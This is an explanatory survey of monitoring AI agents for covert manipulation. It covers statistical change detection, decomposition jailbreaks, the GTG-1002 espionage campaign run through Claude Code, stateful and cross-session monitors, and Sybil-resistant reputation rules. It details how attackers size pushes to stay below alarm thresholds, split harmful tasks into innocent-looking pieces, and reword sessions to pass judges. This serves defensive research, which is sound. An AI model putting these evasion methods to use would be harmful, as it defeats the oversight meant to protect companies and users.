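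CUSUM must be tuned to a particular size of push, and *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) warns that a poor choice can greatly reduce its power. If the true push is less than half the size it was tuned to, the running total drifts downwards during the attack, and only chance can lift it to the limit and raise an alarm. Suppose the company tunes CUSUM to pushes of 2 points, or one standard deviation, and the supplier pushes by 0.4 points. The average delay is about 890 messages, compared with 217 for a correctly tuned rule. If the company wants fewer false alarms, such as one in a million messages, the delay becomes about 14,500, compared with 445 for a correctly tuned rule. The 2021 paper offers a version that needs no minimum size of push, and an older remedy tests for every push above a chosen minimum.

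### When the attacker knows the false-alarm limit

An attacker can still do some damage against a perfectly tuned CUSUM by choosing the size of the push. CUSUM catches a large push early, and a tiny one achieves little before the alarm. In *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025), the same three researchers looked for the push that does the most damage, measured as its size multiplied by the average detection delay. The table applies their formulas to the supplier, with one false alarm per 10,000 messages and CUSUM tuned to the exact push in each row.

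| Push per message | Average messages before the alarm | Points gained by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 15 | 30 |
| 0.4 points | 217 | 87 |
| 0.066 points | 2,330 | 154 |
| 0.02 points | 5,630 | 113 |
| 0.002 points | 9,370 | 19 |

The most damaging push in this example is about 0.066 points. In the last two rows, the delay approaches the 10,000 messages between false alarms, so an alarm is weak evidence of an attack. Ramtin and colleagues show that the most damaging push shrinks as 1/√γ, where γ is the average number of messages between false alarms, and that the damage grows as √γ. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer therefore lets a patient attacker do about ten times as much damage.

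For a supplier that needs only 40 points, the deadline matters more than this optimum. Ten agents that each report once a week take four and a half years to produce 2,330 reports, and the contract is signed long before then. The supplier would typically be caught after gaining 30 points if it used pushes of 2 points. Pushes of 0.4 points would gain it all 40 in ten weeks, which is less than half the average time to an alarm.

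### Weak pushes in many streams

The problem is different in a marketplace with a million accounts, where an unknown few may carry a push. A million harmless accounts would produce some very high scores by chance, so looking at the highest scores isn't enough. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) retells a story that the statistician John Tukey used to illustrate this. A young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests came out significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

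Donoho and Jin asked when any method can tell that some streams carry a push, if nobody knows which ones. Each of n streams gives one score, measured in standard deviations from its normal average. The attacker raises the average in a fraction n^−β of the streams, by √(2r ln n). A β of ½ means that √n streams carry the push, and a β close to 1 means that only a handful do. The strength r is relative to the highest score that n harmless streams usually produce, so with r below 1 the pushed streams don't stand out from the luckiest harmless ones. For very large n, detection is possible only if r is above a boundary:

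- β − ½, when β is between ½ and ¾
- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between ¾ and 1

No method can detect a push below the boundary. With a million streams, the highest harmless score is around 5.3. If 100 of them carry the push, the boundary is at about 2.1 standard deviations, and if only 10 do, it is at about 3.1. These figures are rough because the theory is exact only as the number of streams grows without limit.

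Higher criticism is a method that works all the way down to the boundary. It counts how many streams exceed each of many thresholds, compares every count with the number expected by chance, and takes the largest discrepancy. In a review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2015) simulated a million streams, of which 1,000 carried a push of two standard deviations. The higher criticism scores were well separated from those of harmless data, because about 1,350 harmless streams exceed three standard deviations by chance, give or take 37, and the attack adds about 157 more. By contrast, at a 1% false-positive rate, a test of the highest score alone would detect this attack about 15% of the time, and a test of the sum of all scores would detect it about 37% of the time.

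Detecting that an attack exists is easier than identifying which streams are part of it. Only about one in ten of the streams above three standard deviations carries a push, so the company has grounds for an investigation but not for closing accounts.

An attacker who controls enough streams does best by spreading the push thinly. Pushes of 0.002 standard deviations on all million streams add up to 2,000, and the best possible test has 37% recall against them. With pushes on just 100 streams, the hidden total at the detection boundary is only about 215. A monitor can also combine the two approaches by running a CUSUM on every stream and adding up suitably transformed totals. *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (2015) proves that such a sum achieves the shortest possible delay for normally distributed data, and that the delay depends on the fraction of streams affected. Earlier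 simulations had found relatively long delays when few streams changed.

### Attacks that leave no statistical trace

The square-root law applies to attackers who leave a little evidence. For attackers who leave none, the theory leads to opposite conclusions about how much harm is possible, depending on what the monitor can observe.

*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) proves limits on the damage an attacker can do by replacing the commands sent to a machine. The controller observes the machine through noisy sensors and may use any detection method. An attack that no method can detect better than by guessing has a KL divergence of zero and causes no loss of performance. Attackers who leave some evidence, measured by this divergence, can do limited damage. In a system with one sensor reading, evidence of 0.02 per step lets them add an error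 of at most 31% of the normal variance of the controller's predictions. Cutting the evidence to 0.005 lowers the limit to 15%, so a quarter of the evidence allows about half the damage.

An attacker who controls what an agent observes can sometimes do harm without changing how often the agent sees each observation. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) call these *Illusory Attacks* and illustrate them with a one-step game. The game starts in state A a third of the time and in state B two-thirds of the time, and the agent has to choose the action that suits the state. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces the agent's average reward from 1 to 0, but the attack is detectable because the agent now sees A two-thirds of the time. The attacker can avoid this by showing B whenever the state is A, and showing A in half of the cases when it is B. The agent then sees A and B exactly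 as often as before, so the KL divergence between the normal and attacked observations is zero, but the average reward still falls to 1/6.

The two results differ because Bai's controller measures the consequences of the attack, while the deceived agent can't independently observe the true state or, during the attack, its reward. A supplier could exploit the same gap by swapping good and bad reviews between companies. The overall mix of reviews would look normal, so monitoring it wouldn't reveal the swap. Comparing the reviews with delivery records could, if the supplier can't alter those records too.

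Illusory attacks also worked in larger simulations, where the attackers learned to keep the evidence small. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested them on four standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. A CUSUM detector with a 3% false-positive rate caught older attacks almost every time but rarely caught the illusory ones. Ten volunteers who watched videos of two of the tasks also spotted the older attacks but found the illusory ones about as suspicious as normal footage, though ten people are too few to rule out a modest difference. The attackers also knew how the simulated world worked and had set their evidence limit to match the detector's measured sensitivity.

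Small pushes are most dangerous in systems that amplify them. Khazraei and Pajic analysed unstable machines that need constant correction to stay under control. Their attacker falsifies the sensor readings, starting with a tiny error that the machine's instability enlarges. The readings still look normal to the controller, so the total evidence of an attack never exceeds a fixed limit, which the attacker can make as low as desired. Meanwhile the machine can move arbitrarily far from a safe state. In their simulation, an inverted pendulum fell over while the detector's readings showed no change. The square-root law doesn't hold here because the harm grows where the monitor has no unfalsified measurement. The attacker needs detailed knowledge of the machine and, in the basic version, control of all its sensors. A population of agents close to its critical mass may amplify small pushes in a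 similar way, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

Defenders can use the same mathematics. Dong and Teixeira first work out which constant bias would be hardest to detect for a given amount of harm, then design the monitor to make that bias as easy to detect as possible. They assume the attacker can reach only some of the sensors.

### Where language breaks the assumptions

The clearest of these results assume independent observations, a known normal distribution and a push that shows up in a measured number. All three assumptions can fail for messages between agents.

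**Independence** matters because chance errors cancel only if they are unrelated. Besides sharing flaws, all ten agents may react to the same news about a supplier. If any two harmless reports had a correlation of just 0.05, recall for the supplier's 100 pushes would fall from 37% to 7% at a 1% false-positive rate. Recall would still be 7% with 400 reports, compared with 95% if the errors were independent. If a monitor ignored the correlation, a threshold meant to give 1% false positives on 100 reports would give 17%. Comparing the supplier with its rivals would remove errors that affect all of them equally, but not errors specific to that supplier. Dependence can also help the defender, since Bai and colleagues show that an attack becomes easier to detect if it makes successive readings more predictable from one another.

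**The distribution of clean messages** has to be estimated from data, and small errors in the estimate matter when the push is small. An average over 2,500 clean messages has a standard error of 0.02 standard deviations, as large as the push that the supplier could hide over 10,000 messages. A company may not collect that many clean messages before it changes its model or instructions, which also changes the distribution. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline from live traffic may include the pushes in that baseline.

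Even with good data, the textbook distribution can be misleading. When Donoho and Jin applied higher criticism to gene activity in leukaemia patients, the standard normal distribution gave a probability of about 1 in 20,000 that chance alone would produce so high a result. When they estimated the probability by shuffling the data instead, it was about 1 in 100. A monitor with an error of this size would raise 200 times as many false alarms as its designers expected. Attackers have the same difficulty, because they need to know what normal looks like to imitate it, though most of the proofs assume they have that knowledge.

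A push is easy to measure when it is a number of points, but a monitor has to assign a score to a persuasive sentence before it can measure the push. If the score captures only half of a push of 0.2 standard deviations, the monitor needs 1,600 messages instead of 400 to reach 95% recall. If the score doesn't respond to the push at all, as when a fact-checker reads the supplier's true but selective delivery reports, more messages don't help. However, a supplier that shifts scores by an undetectable amount may repeat stock phrases across messages, and a monitor that compares wording could catch it much sooner than would be expected from the scores alone.

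## What happens when an attack is spread over many turns or sessions?

A stateful monitor is more likely to catch an attack split into harmless-looking pieces than a monitor that checks each message alone. How much more likely depends on whether it keeps a running score, a short list of the most suspicious messages, or the complete log. In one recent comparison, the short list worked better than the complete log, even though the log contains more information.

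### The GTG-1002 campaign

Real attackers already split their work this way. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

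The group's software broke each intrusion into technical tasks and handed them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defences. The software tracked progress and combined results from many sessions, so an agent could do its part without context showing what the whole operation was for.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. The company then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. At its peak the campaign produced thousands of requests, often several a second, according to Anthropic's shorter summary. A supplier who sends one mild message a week leaves far fewer traces. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaign had been running or which signals exposed it, so the case is weak evidence for any particular kind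 of monitor.

### Why the pieces look harmless

Asking an agent to find out how a company formats its email addresses is routine, and so is asking it to draft a notice from an IT department. These requests become recognisable as parts of a phishing attack only when someone asks the agent to send the notice to the company's staff and collect their replies. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) formally defines this kind of failure. In its definition, the session as a whole violates a policy, each turn scores below the monitor's threshold when read alone, and a score that takes the earlier turns into account would cross a threshold of its own. A better judge of single messages can't detect the attack if the harmful meaning exists only in the combination.

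Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from splitting up an attack in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025). Their benchmark, BSD (Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses), needed questions that a weak model without safeguards couldn't answer, and that a strong model could answer but would refuse. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing questions to be more dangerous, then filtered 4,800 candidates down to 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions.

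The simulated attacker used a weak model to break each question into innocent-looking parts, a strong model to answer the parts it was willing to answer, and the weak model again to put the answers together. With GPT-5 as the strong model, asking the biology questions directly produced a correct answer 1% of the time. The best conventional jailbreak, which tried to talk the model out of refusing, reached 19%, and the best decomposition attack reached 51%. Some of those answers were lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice. But GPT-5 answered 48% of the parts, even though it refused almost all of the original questions.

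Brown and colleagues then tested whether a monitor could distinguish parts of the refused questions from parts of similar questions that models answer. They used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a small open model that labels messages safe or unsafe. On single parts, its AUC was 0.60, not far above guessing. After training on a fifth of the data, which included examples of this exact attack, its AUC rose to 0.76. The same training raised its AUC on jailbreaks from 0.71 to 0.89. If the scores were normally distributed, as in the supplier calculations, an AUC of 0.76 would mean a recall of about 9% at a 1% false-positive rate.

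### Adding up scores over a conversation

The simplest form of memory is a single number for each conversation, which the monitor updates after every message. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) shows why averaging the message scores fails. If every message scores 0.5, the average stays at 0.5 however long the attack goes on, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.7 never raises an alarm. Giving later messages more weight doesn't help, because a weighted average can't exceed the highest score in it.

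Corll's alternative starts from the highest-scoring message and adds to it:

- 0.45 times the share of messages that contain any suspicious phrase
- 0.15 for each category of suspicious phrase after the first
- 0.2 if the scores rise over at least three messages in a row
- 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message

The monitor blocks a conversation when its score reaches 0.7. Four messages that each score 0.5 in the same category give 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, while a single message scoring 0.3 among four gives 0.3 + 0.11 = 0.41. The monitor scores each message using lists of phrases, so it needs no language model and can run on all traffic.

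On 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations, this rule had 90.8% recall at a 1.2% false-positive rate. This mostly tests the rule's arithmetic, because Corll assembled nearly all the attacks from known attack sentences, sorted into the detector's own categories. On two other collections, whose attackers used innocuous language, recall was zero, because adding up scores can't detect an attack when every score is zero.

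CUSUM, the running total that resets at zero, treats persistence differently. The table shows the results of applying several rules to invented conversations. For CUSUM, the monitor subtracts 0.2 from each score before adding it to the total, and the table gives the highest total reached.

| Scores of the messages | Average | Plain sum | Peak plus accumulation | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 messages, the last scores 0.5, the others 0 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.3 |
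| 4 messages, all 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| 20 messages, all 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.95 | 6 |
| 20 messages, every fifth scores 0.5, the others 0 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.3 |
| 20 messages, all 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.55 | 0 |

Corll's rule separates a persistent attack from an isolated odd message, but it uses the share of suspicious messages, not their number, so 20 of them score no higher than 4. CUSUM keeps rising as the attack continues. Neither rule responds much when harmless messages separate the suspicious ones, as in the fourth conversation. A plain sum does respond, but it gives the same total to a long conversation of slightly unusual messages, which may be harmless. If CUSUM subtracted only 0.05, its total would rise to 1.2 for the fourth conversation and 1.0 for the fifth, which leaves little room for a threshold between them.

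*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) monitor for gradual jailbreaks, in which a user leads a model step by step towards something it would refuse if asked directly. At each turn, the monitor derives a risk score from a language model's internal activations and uses it to update a running total. When the total nears the limit, the monitor simulates several hostile and several harmless continuations, and raises an alarm if their totals diverge sharply.

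On three collections of attacks, the alarm came on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied. Five guardrails that judge each turn separately raised the alarm, on average, after the model had complied. Yan and colleagues found that the early warning came mainly from the simulated continuations, while CUSUM mainly reduced false alarms. The false-positive rate was still 6.6% to 8.0%, so a service with 2,000 harmless conversations a day would get 132 to 160 false alarms each day, which is far too many if attacks are rare.

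A monitor can track how a conversation changes instead of adding up suspicion. Mishra and colleagues follow three trends: how far the topic has moved from the opening request, how much sensitive information the answers have revealed in total, and whether the model refuses less often than before. A weighted combination of the three detected attacks poorly, with an AUC of about 0.60 on their synthetic conversations. A small model that reads the whole sequence did much better. Trained only on synthetic conversations, it reached an AUC of 0.919 on 972 conversations with human-written attacks.

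That figure may overstate the method's performance, because the attacks and the harmless conversations came from different collections and could differ in other ways. Qwen3Guard, an open guard model that simply read the full transcript, reached 0.997 on the same conversations. Mishra and colleagues also found a serious flaw in the CoSafe collection. Every gradual attack in it had three user messages and every harmless conversation had one, so counting messages was enough for a perfect AUC. A stateful monitor can score very well on such data without having learned anything about attacks. All the conversations in Mishra and colleagues' own comparison had three user messages.

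### Keeping the most suspicious messages

A running score does not record how the messages relate to one another, which matters most in a decomposition attack. If a monitor keeps some of the messages themselves, a language model can read them together.

The simplest version reads a user's most recent messages. Brown and colleagues found that a window of fewer than 100 messages worked well when half the messages were harmful. It failed when the attacker mixed in many harmless messages, which pushed the earlier harmful ones out of the window.

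Their stronger design scores every message as it arrives and keeps the 30 most suspicious, however old they are. A model then reads the 30 together and decides whether the user is harmful. If so, the service refuses the user's further requests. In the tests, each simulated user had sent between 10 and 400 messages. When the trained Llama-Guard-3-8B read the saved messages, the AUC rose only from 0.76 for single messages to 0.79 for users. With the larger Llama-3-70B, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. If scores were normally distributed, the larger model's gain would raise recall from about 6% to 21% at a 1% false-positive rate. The model's ability to connect messages seems to matter at least as much as the buffer of saved messages.

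Harmless messages also weaken this design, though less than they weaken the window. For a user with 400 messages, the buffer holds the 30 that look worst out of context. An innocent user's worst 30 may look bad when a model reads them together, and harmless messages that look similar to an attacker's few harmful ones may take their places in the buffer. Brown and colleagues found that enough harmless traffic could significantly raise the false-positive rate of every classifier they tested. The method also requires the service to link all of a user's messages, which an attacker can prevent by switching accounts.

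A buffer works only if at least some pieces of the attack stand out. The supplier's weekly pushes look like ordinary sales copy, so a buffer that ranks messages by suspicion would discard most of them and keep a rival's clumsy spam. CUSUM suits this attack better because it counts every message, including those that score only slightly above average. A company worried about both kinds of attack would need both a buffer and CUSUM.

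### Reading the whole log

Language models can now read a million tokens (word fragments) or more at once, so a monitor could read everything instead of choosing what to read. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this idea with a benchmark called CSTM-Bench. It contains 26 attacks, each split into several pieces scattered among harmless sessions. The attacks target seven kinds of agent, such as a customer-support assistant or a code reviewer, each with written rules about what it may do. The benchmark also includes 14 ordinary harmless scenarios and 14 harmless ones that resemble attacks, such as a long run of approvals that ends with one more request.

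Azarafrooz compared three monitors, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. One judged each session separately, another read the complete log in order, and the third read a buffer of up to 50 entries, ranked by how surprising each message was.

At first, the single-session judge caught all 26 attacks. Azarafrooz then had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, reword the flagged sessions to get them past the judge. The rewording had to keep concrete details such as file names and web addresses, which a monitor could use to connect the sessions. The judge accepted 90 of the 113 flagged sessions after they were reworded.

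| Monitor | Attacks caught, original | Attacks caught, reworded | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50-entry buffer | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The rewording targeted only the single-session judge, but it reduced the full-log monitor's recall almost as much, and both lost nearly half. The buffer still caught 19 of 26 attacks (73%), with false alarms on 3 of the 14 hard harmless scenarios (21%).

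The full-log monitor caught 5 of the 12 reworded attacks that the single-session judge missed, mostly those whose preserved details recurred in several sessions. But it missed 6 of the 14 that the judge still caught. After the rewording, most sessions in those logs read like authorised work, and the monitor apparently dismissed the few suspicious ones as noise. The longest log filled only 15% of the model's context window, so a lack of space didn't cause the misses.

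Reading every session both separately and as part of the log would catch the attacks that either method catches, and adding the buffer would raise the total to 21 of 26. It would also combine their false alarms, flagging at least 9 of the 14 hard harmless scenarios.

Azarafrooz argues that the buffer works because it removes the mass of harmless messages before the model reads anything, but that may be only part of the explanation. The buffer has room for 50 messages and each attack scenario contained only 22 to 40, so its size limit alone would not have removed any. The buffer also merges similar messages, puts the most surprising ones first and comes with different instructions for the model, and any of these could have helped.

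The numbers are also small. On the reworded attacks, the buffer monitor caught seven that the full-log monitor missed, and missed one that the full-log monitor caught. If the two monitors were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time. All the data are synthetic, and every monitor and the rewording model came from the same company, so the results may not carry over to other models. Azarafrooz presents the results as a first look at the designs, without precise detection rates.

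Another weakness of a full log is that the attacker writes part of it. Pieces of text that look harmless in separate sessions can form an instruction to the monitor once the log joins them. An attacker can also claim in a later session that everything before it was an authorised drill. The monitor cannot verify this claim, so CSTM-Bench counts a monitor that withdraws its alarm because of it as having missed the attack.

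Cost may decide which monitor some companies use. A monitor that rereads the whole log after each of 1,000 equally long messages reads about 500,000 messages in total, while one with a 50-message buffer reads about 50,000. The difference in cost is smaller than this suggests, because a model can reuse its earlier work on the part of a text that hasn't changed. A log only grows at the end, so nearly all of that work remains usable. A buffer is reordered when a more suspicious message arrives, and in CSTM-Bench only 44% of it, on average, stayed in place from one check to the next.

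### Whether the alarm comes at the right time

Scoring a monitor by AUC over a whole conversation gives full credit for an alarm at any point, even after the harm. In *SafeDream*, Yan and colleagues measured time from the moment the model complied. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, also penalise alarms that come too early. Their benchmark has about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of agents at work, including decomposition attacks, prompt injections that reach the agent through a tool such as an email reader, harmless counterparts, and cases in which the agent refuses to continue.

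For each attack, the benchmark defines a harm window, which starts at the first message in which the agent commits to a harmful action and ends at the tool call that completes the attacker's goal. In one example, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, decides to send it at message 25 and mails stolen financial data to the attacker at message 68. The window therefore runs from message 25 to message 68. An alarm at message 14 counts as early, because drafting the email does no harm, and an alarm at message 71 is too late.

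The table shows results for monitors running on Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open model from Google. Recall and timing are the best values each monitor could reach while raising false alarms on at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor judges | AUC, decomposition | Recall, decomposition | First alarm in the window, decomposition | AUC, injection | First alarm in the window, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
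| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 62% |
| The content of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | no usable threshold |
| The agent's latest action, with the conversation as context | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 95% |
| Suspicious quotes taken from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 90% |

On decomposition attacks, the monitors that focus on the agent's actions therefore raised their first alarm inside the window in only 33% to 50% of harmful transcripts, despite AUCs of 0.90 or higher. With Qwen3.6 27B in place of Gemma, the range was 36% to 54%. Even these figures are optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues chose each threshold on the same harmless transcripts used to measure false alarms. Setting Gemma's thresholds on separate data lowered the share by about 12 percentage points on average.

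Nearly all the misplaced alarms were early. Most of those the researchers inspected came at preparatory steps that did no harm themselves, and allowing alarms up to four messages before the window raised the share by 14 to 27 points. An early alarm that sends the conversation to a human reviewer leaves more time to prevent harm. But if the alarm stops the agent automatically, the company may have little evidence to justify stopping it, and anyone who later investigates will be looking at the wrong message.

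The 10% limit on false alarms is also generous. When Pramod and colleagues lowered it to 2%, five of the six combinations of main monitor design and attack type had no usable threshold on Gemma, because too many harmless transcripts received the highest possible score.

The monitor that read only the current message had an AUC of 0.90 on decomposition attacks, compared with 0.60 for the untrained monitor in BSD. The BSD attacks are split into questions that resemble ordinary biology, while the attacks in the agent transcripts eventually require someone to log in with a stolen password or send the stolen data, which looks suspicious even without context. An attacker who wants only information can hide the attack better than one who needs an agent to do something conspicuous.

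### Judging actions instead of content

The middle rows of the table also show that whether a monitor judges content or actions matters far more for injections than for decomposition. Every injection transcript contains the malicious instruction, even the harmless ones, in which the agent reads it and carries on with its real task. A monitor can therefore tell harmful transcripts from harmless ones only by judging what the agent did.

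To isolate this effect, Pramod and colleagues changed a short prompt from earlier work so that the monitor also read the agent's messages and judged its latest action. The AUC on injections rose from 0.51 to 0.85 with Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.99 with Qwen3.6. For the longer prompts in the table, judging actions lowered the AUC on decomposition by only 0.008. Judging actions helped on injections with all nine models that ran both versions, although the gain was modest on the smallest, Qwen3.5 2B.

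Judging an agent's actions generalises across attacks because every attack, wherever it begins, has to end in something the agent does. But threatening content still influenced the monitors to some extent. When an agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that were supposed to judge its actions still raised an alarm in 28% to 48% of cases on most models. These false alarms are harmful because they interrupt agents that have just behaved correctly.

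The supplier's attack would be hard for such a monitor to detect, because a scoring agent is supposed to take actions like raising a score by 0.4 points. The first clearly harmful action may be signing the contract. The company's rule about which factors may change a score would have to cover a longer period, for example by forbidding an unexplained total rise of more than 5 points.

Teams add another difficulty because the pieces of a task can go to different agents. Pramod and colleagues point out that a monitor assigned to one worker then has the same problem as a monitor that reads only one message. They suggest watching the lead agent, whose record contains every request it sent. In a team without a lead agent, a monitor has to combine several records to find the same evidence. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the attackers' own software kept track of the whole attack, so Anthropic had to reconstruct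 the campaign from the separate sessions and accounts.

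## What does an attacker gain from many identities?

With many identities, an attacker can make each push smaller and make the identities appear to confirm one another. Suppose the company lets agents from other firms score suppliers alongside nine of its own, all with equal weight, and the supplier secretly runs some of those outside agents. A single false agent can't lift the supplier's average from 70 to 74 with its own score, but five could by each giving a score of about 81, and nine could by each giving 78.

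Spreading the push across identities also leaves less evidence, because the evidence from each identity grows with the square of its push. If ten identities each push a tenth as hard as one would, each leaves a hundredth of the evidence and all ten together leave a tenth. A monitor that links the identities has only that tenth to work with, unless it finds other signs that they act together. If it doesn't link them, it has no earlier evidence against each new identity.

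### Why identities are hard to tell apart

An attack in which one party uses many identities is called a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which introduced the name, considers networks whose members know one another only through messages. Without a trusted authority to guarantee that each party has only one identity, a member has to test newcomers itself or rely on others to vouch for them.

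A test can show that two identities belong to different parties only if one party couldn't pass it twice. For example, a member could send every identity a puzzle that takes up an ordinary computer's whole capacity, and demand all the answers within the same minute. An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still pass as 50 parties. If the member tests newcomers one at a time, an attacker can pass as any number of parties, because the same machine can take the test again under another name.

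Vouching has its own weaknesses. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for it, an attacker with three accepted identities can use them to admit as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with one weak machine can gain many identities if honest members run their tests at different times. It presents one identity to the first three members, another to the next three, and so on, which gives it 33 identities in a network of 99 honest members.

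Douceur concludes that a large network can't keep sybils out by these means unless its members have nearly equal resources, test everyone simultaneously and require each identity to be vouched for by more members than there are bad ones. None of these conditions is realistic on the internet. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that certification by a trusted authority was the most common proposal. It also found that Douceur gives no method for making sure the authority issues only one certificate to each party.

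### Which reputation rules can resist sybils?

A network may not need to count its members correctly if extra identities bring no extra influence. Reputation systems try to achieve this by weighting each agent by how much others trust it. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) established which kinds of rule could work.

Take a small network in which C is the company's own agent, A and B belong to other honest buyers, and M belongs to the supplier. Each link stands for ten good dealings:

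- C trusts A and B.
- A trusts C and B.
- B trusts C, A and M.

A reputation rule is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, so renaming the agents would not change their scores. One example is PageRank, Google's original formula for ranking web pages by the links they receive. Cheng and Friedman proved that under any symmetric rule an agent can use sybils to catch up with someone ranked above it, unless the rule gives everybody the same score.

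*Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems* (Tang, 2008) sketches the proof, which works by copying the network. M creates false agents A′, B′ and C′ and links them to one another in the same way as the real agents, including a link from B′ to M. The network now consists of two mirror images joined at M. A symmetric rule treats both halves alike, so A′ gets the same score as A. If A used to rank above M, the supplier now owns an identity that ranks level with A. According to Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), the theorem holds even if the attacker can add only one identity.

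The copying trick fails if the rule measures trust from a fixed point that the attacker can't imitate. C′ has the same links as C, but the company knows which of the two is its own agent. All the defences below start from such a point, though that alone doesn't stop sybils from helping the attacker.

### EigenTrust and its trusted seeds

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed a rule for file-sharing networks that suffered from fake files. Each agent first counts its good dealings with every other agent, subtracts the bad ones and sets negative results to zero. It then divides by the total, so that everyone has the same amount of trust to give away. An agent's score depends on who trusts it:

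*score = (1 − a) × sum of (each other agent's score × the share of its trust given to this agent) + a × this agent's share of the seed trust*

The seeds are agents that the network's operator trusts from the start. An agent's score is the share of time that a random walker spends at that agent. The walker follows trust links from one agent to the next, but at each step it jumps back to a seed with probability *a*. It also jumps back to a seed whenever it reaches an agent that trusts nobody.

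The table applies this rule to the small network, with *a* set to 0.2, and shows the combined share of all trust that M and its sybils hold. The sybils trust only M, and M trusts only them.

| Where the walker restarts | No sybils | 1 sybil | 96 sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any identity, chosen at random | 16% | 59% | 98% |
| At C, the only seed | 7% | 28% | 28% |

Without a seed, the attacker can take over the network by creating accounts, because the walker restarts more and more often at a false account. With C as the seed, the walker can reach the sybils only along the link from B to M. One sybil still raises M's own score from 7% to 15%, because the walker then moves back and forth between M and the sybil until it restarts. Further sybils add nothing, but a second link from an honest account, A, would raise the group's share to 41%.

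The share of trust that M's group holds therefore depends on the seeds and on how readily honest agents trust others. The group would hold 64% of the trust if M were one of two seeds, and all of it if M were the only seed. Kamvar and colleagues stress that no seed may belong to a malicious group and suggest choosing very few seeds, such as the network's designers. In their simulations, EigenTrust greatly reduced downloads of fake files even when up to 70% of the members colluded.

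A small change to the scoring rule removes the advantage M gains from its first sybil. Tang describes a rule by Sheldon and Hopcroft that counts whether the walker reaches an agent before it restarts, and ignores repeat visits. M then scores 28% with or without sybils, because the walker can't reach them without reaching M first. M can still harm its rivals by withdrawing its trust from them, but it can't overtake an agent with at least twice its score.

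### Maximum flow

Another approach treats trust like water flowing through pipes. Each link can carry an amount equal to its weight, and an agent's score is the most that can flow to it from C. In the small network, B receives 10 directly from C and 10 through A, so it scores 20. A also scores 20. M scores only 10, because its one honest link can carry no more. Sybils can't raise M's score, because any trust that reaches them has already come through that link.

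But each of 100 sybils would also score 10, so a company that added up the scores of everyone who recommends a supplier would count the same trust 100 times. The system in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) avoids this by sending all the votes through the network together, so that they compete for the same links. This limits bogus votes to the number of links between the attacker and honest users. In the small network, the supplier would get one vote.

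Maximum flow stops an agent from raising its own score, but not from raising its rank. Suppose a fifth agent, D, has a link of 5 from A and a link of 10 from M, which gives it a score of 15. If M withdraws its link, D's score drops to 5, below M's 10. Loiseau lists a rule, PathRank, that resists both kinds of manipulation by ranking agents only by their distance from C. M is two links from C and can't shorten that path. It also can't lengthen the shortest path to any closer agent, because that path doesn't pass through M.

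The drawback is that PathRank ignores most of the available information. An agent trusted only by B ranks the same as one trusted by a hundred agents at the same distance as B. Tang found that, across several rules, those that used more of the available information tended to be easier to manipulate. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues argue in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021) that networks whose members do work for one another need stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's.

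### How many sybils get in for each honest link?

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) addresses the slightly different problem of deciding whom to admit. It uses a social network in which links represent trust between users. An attacker can create any number of identities and link them to one another, but needs an honest user's cooperation for each link to the honest part of the network. If such links are rare, they form a bottleneck.

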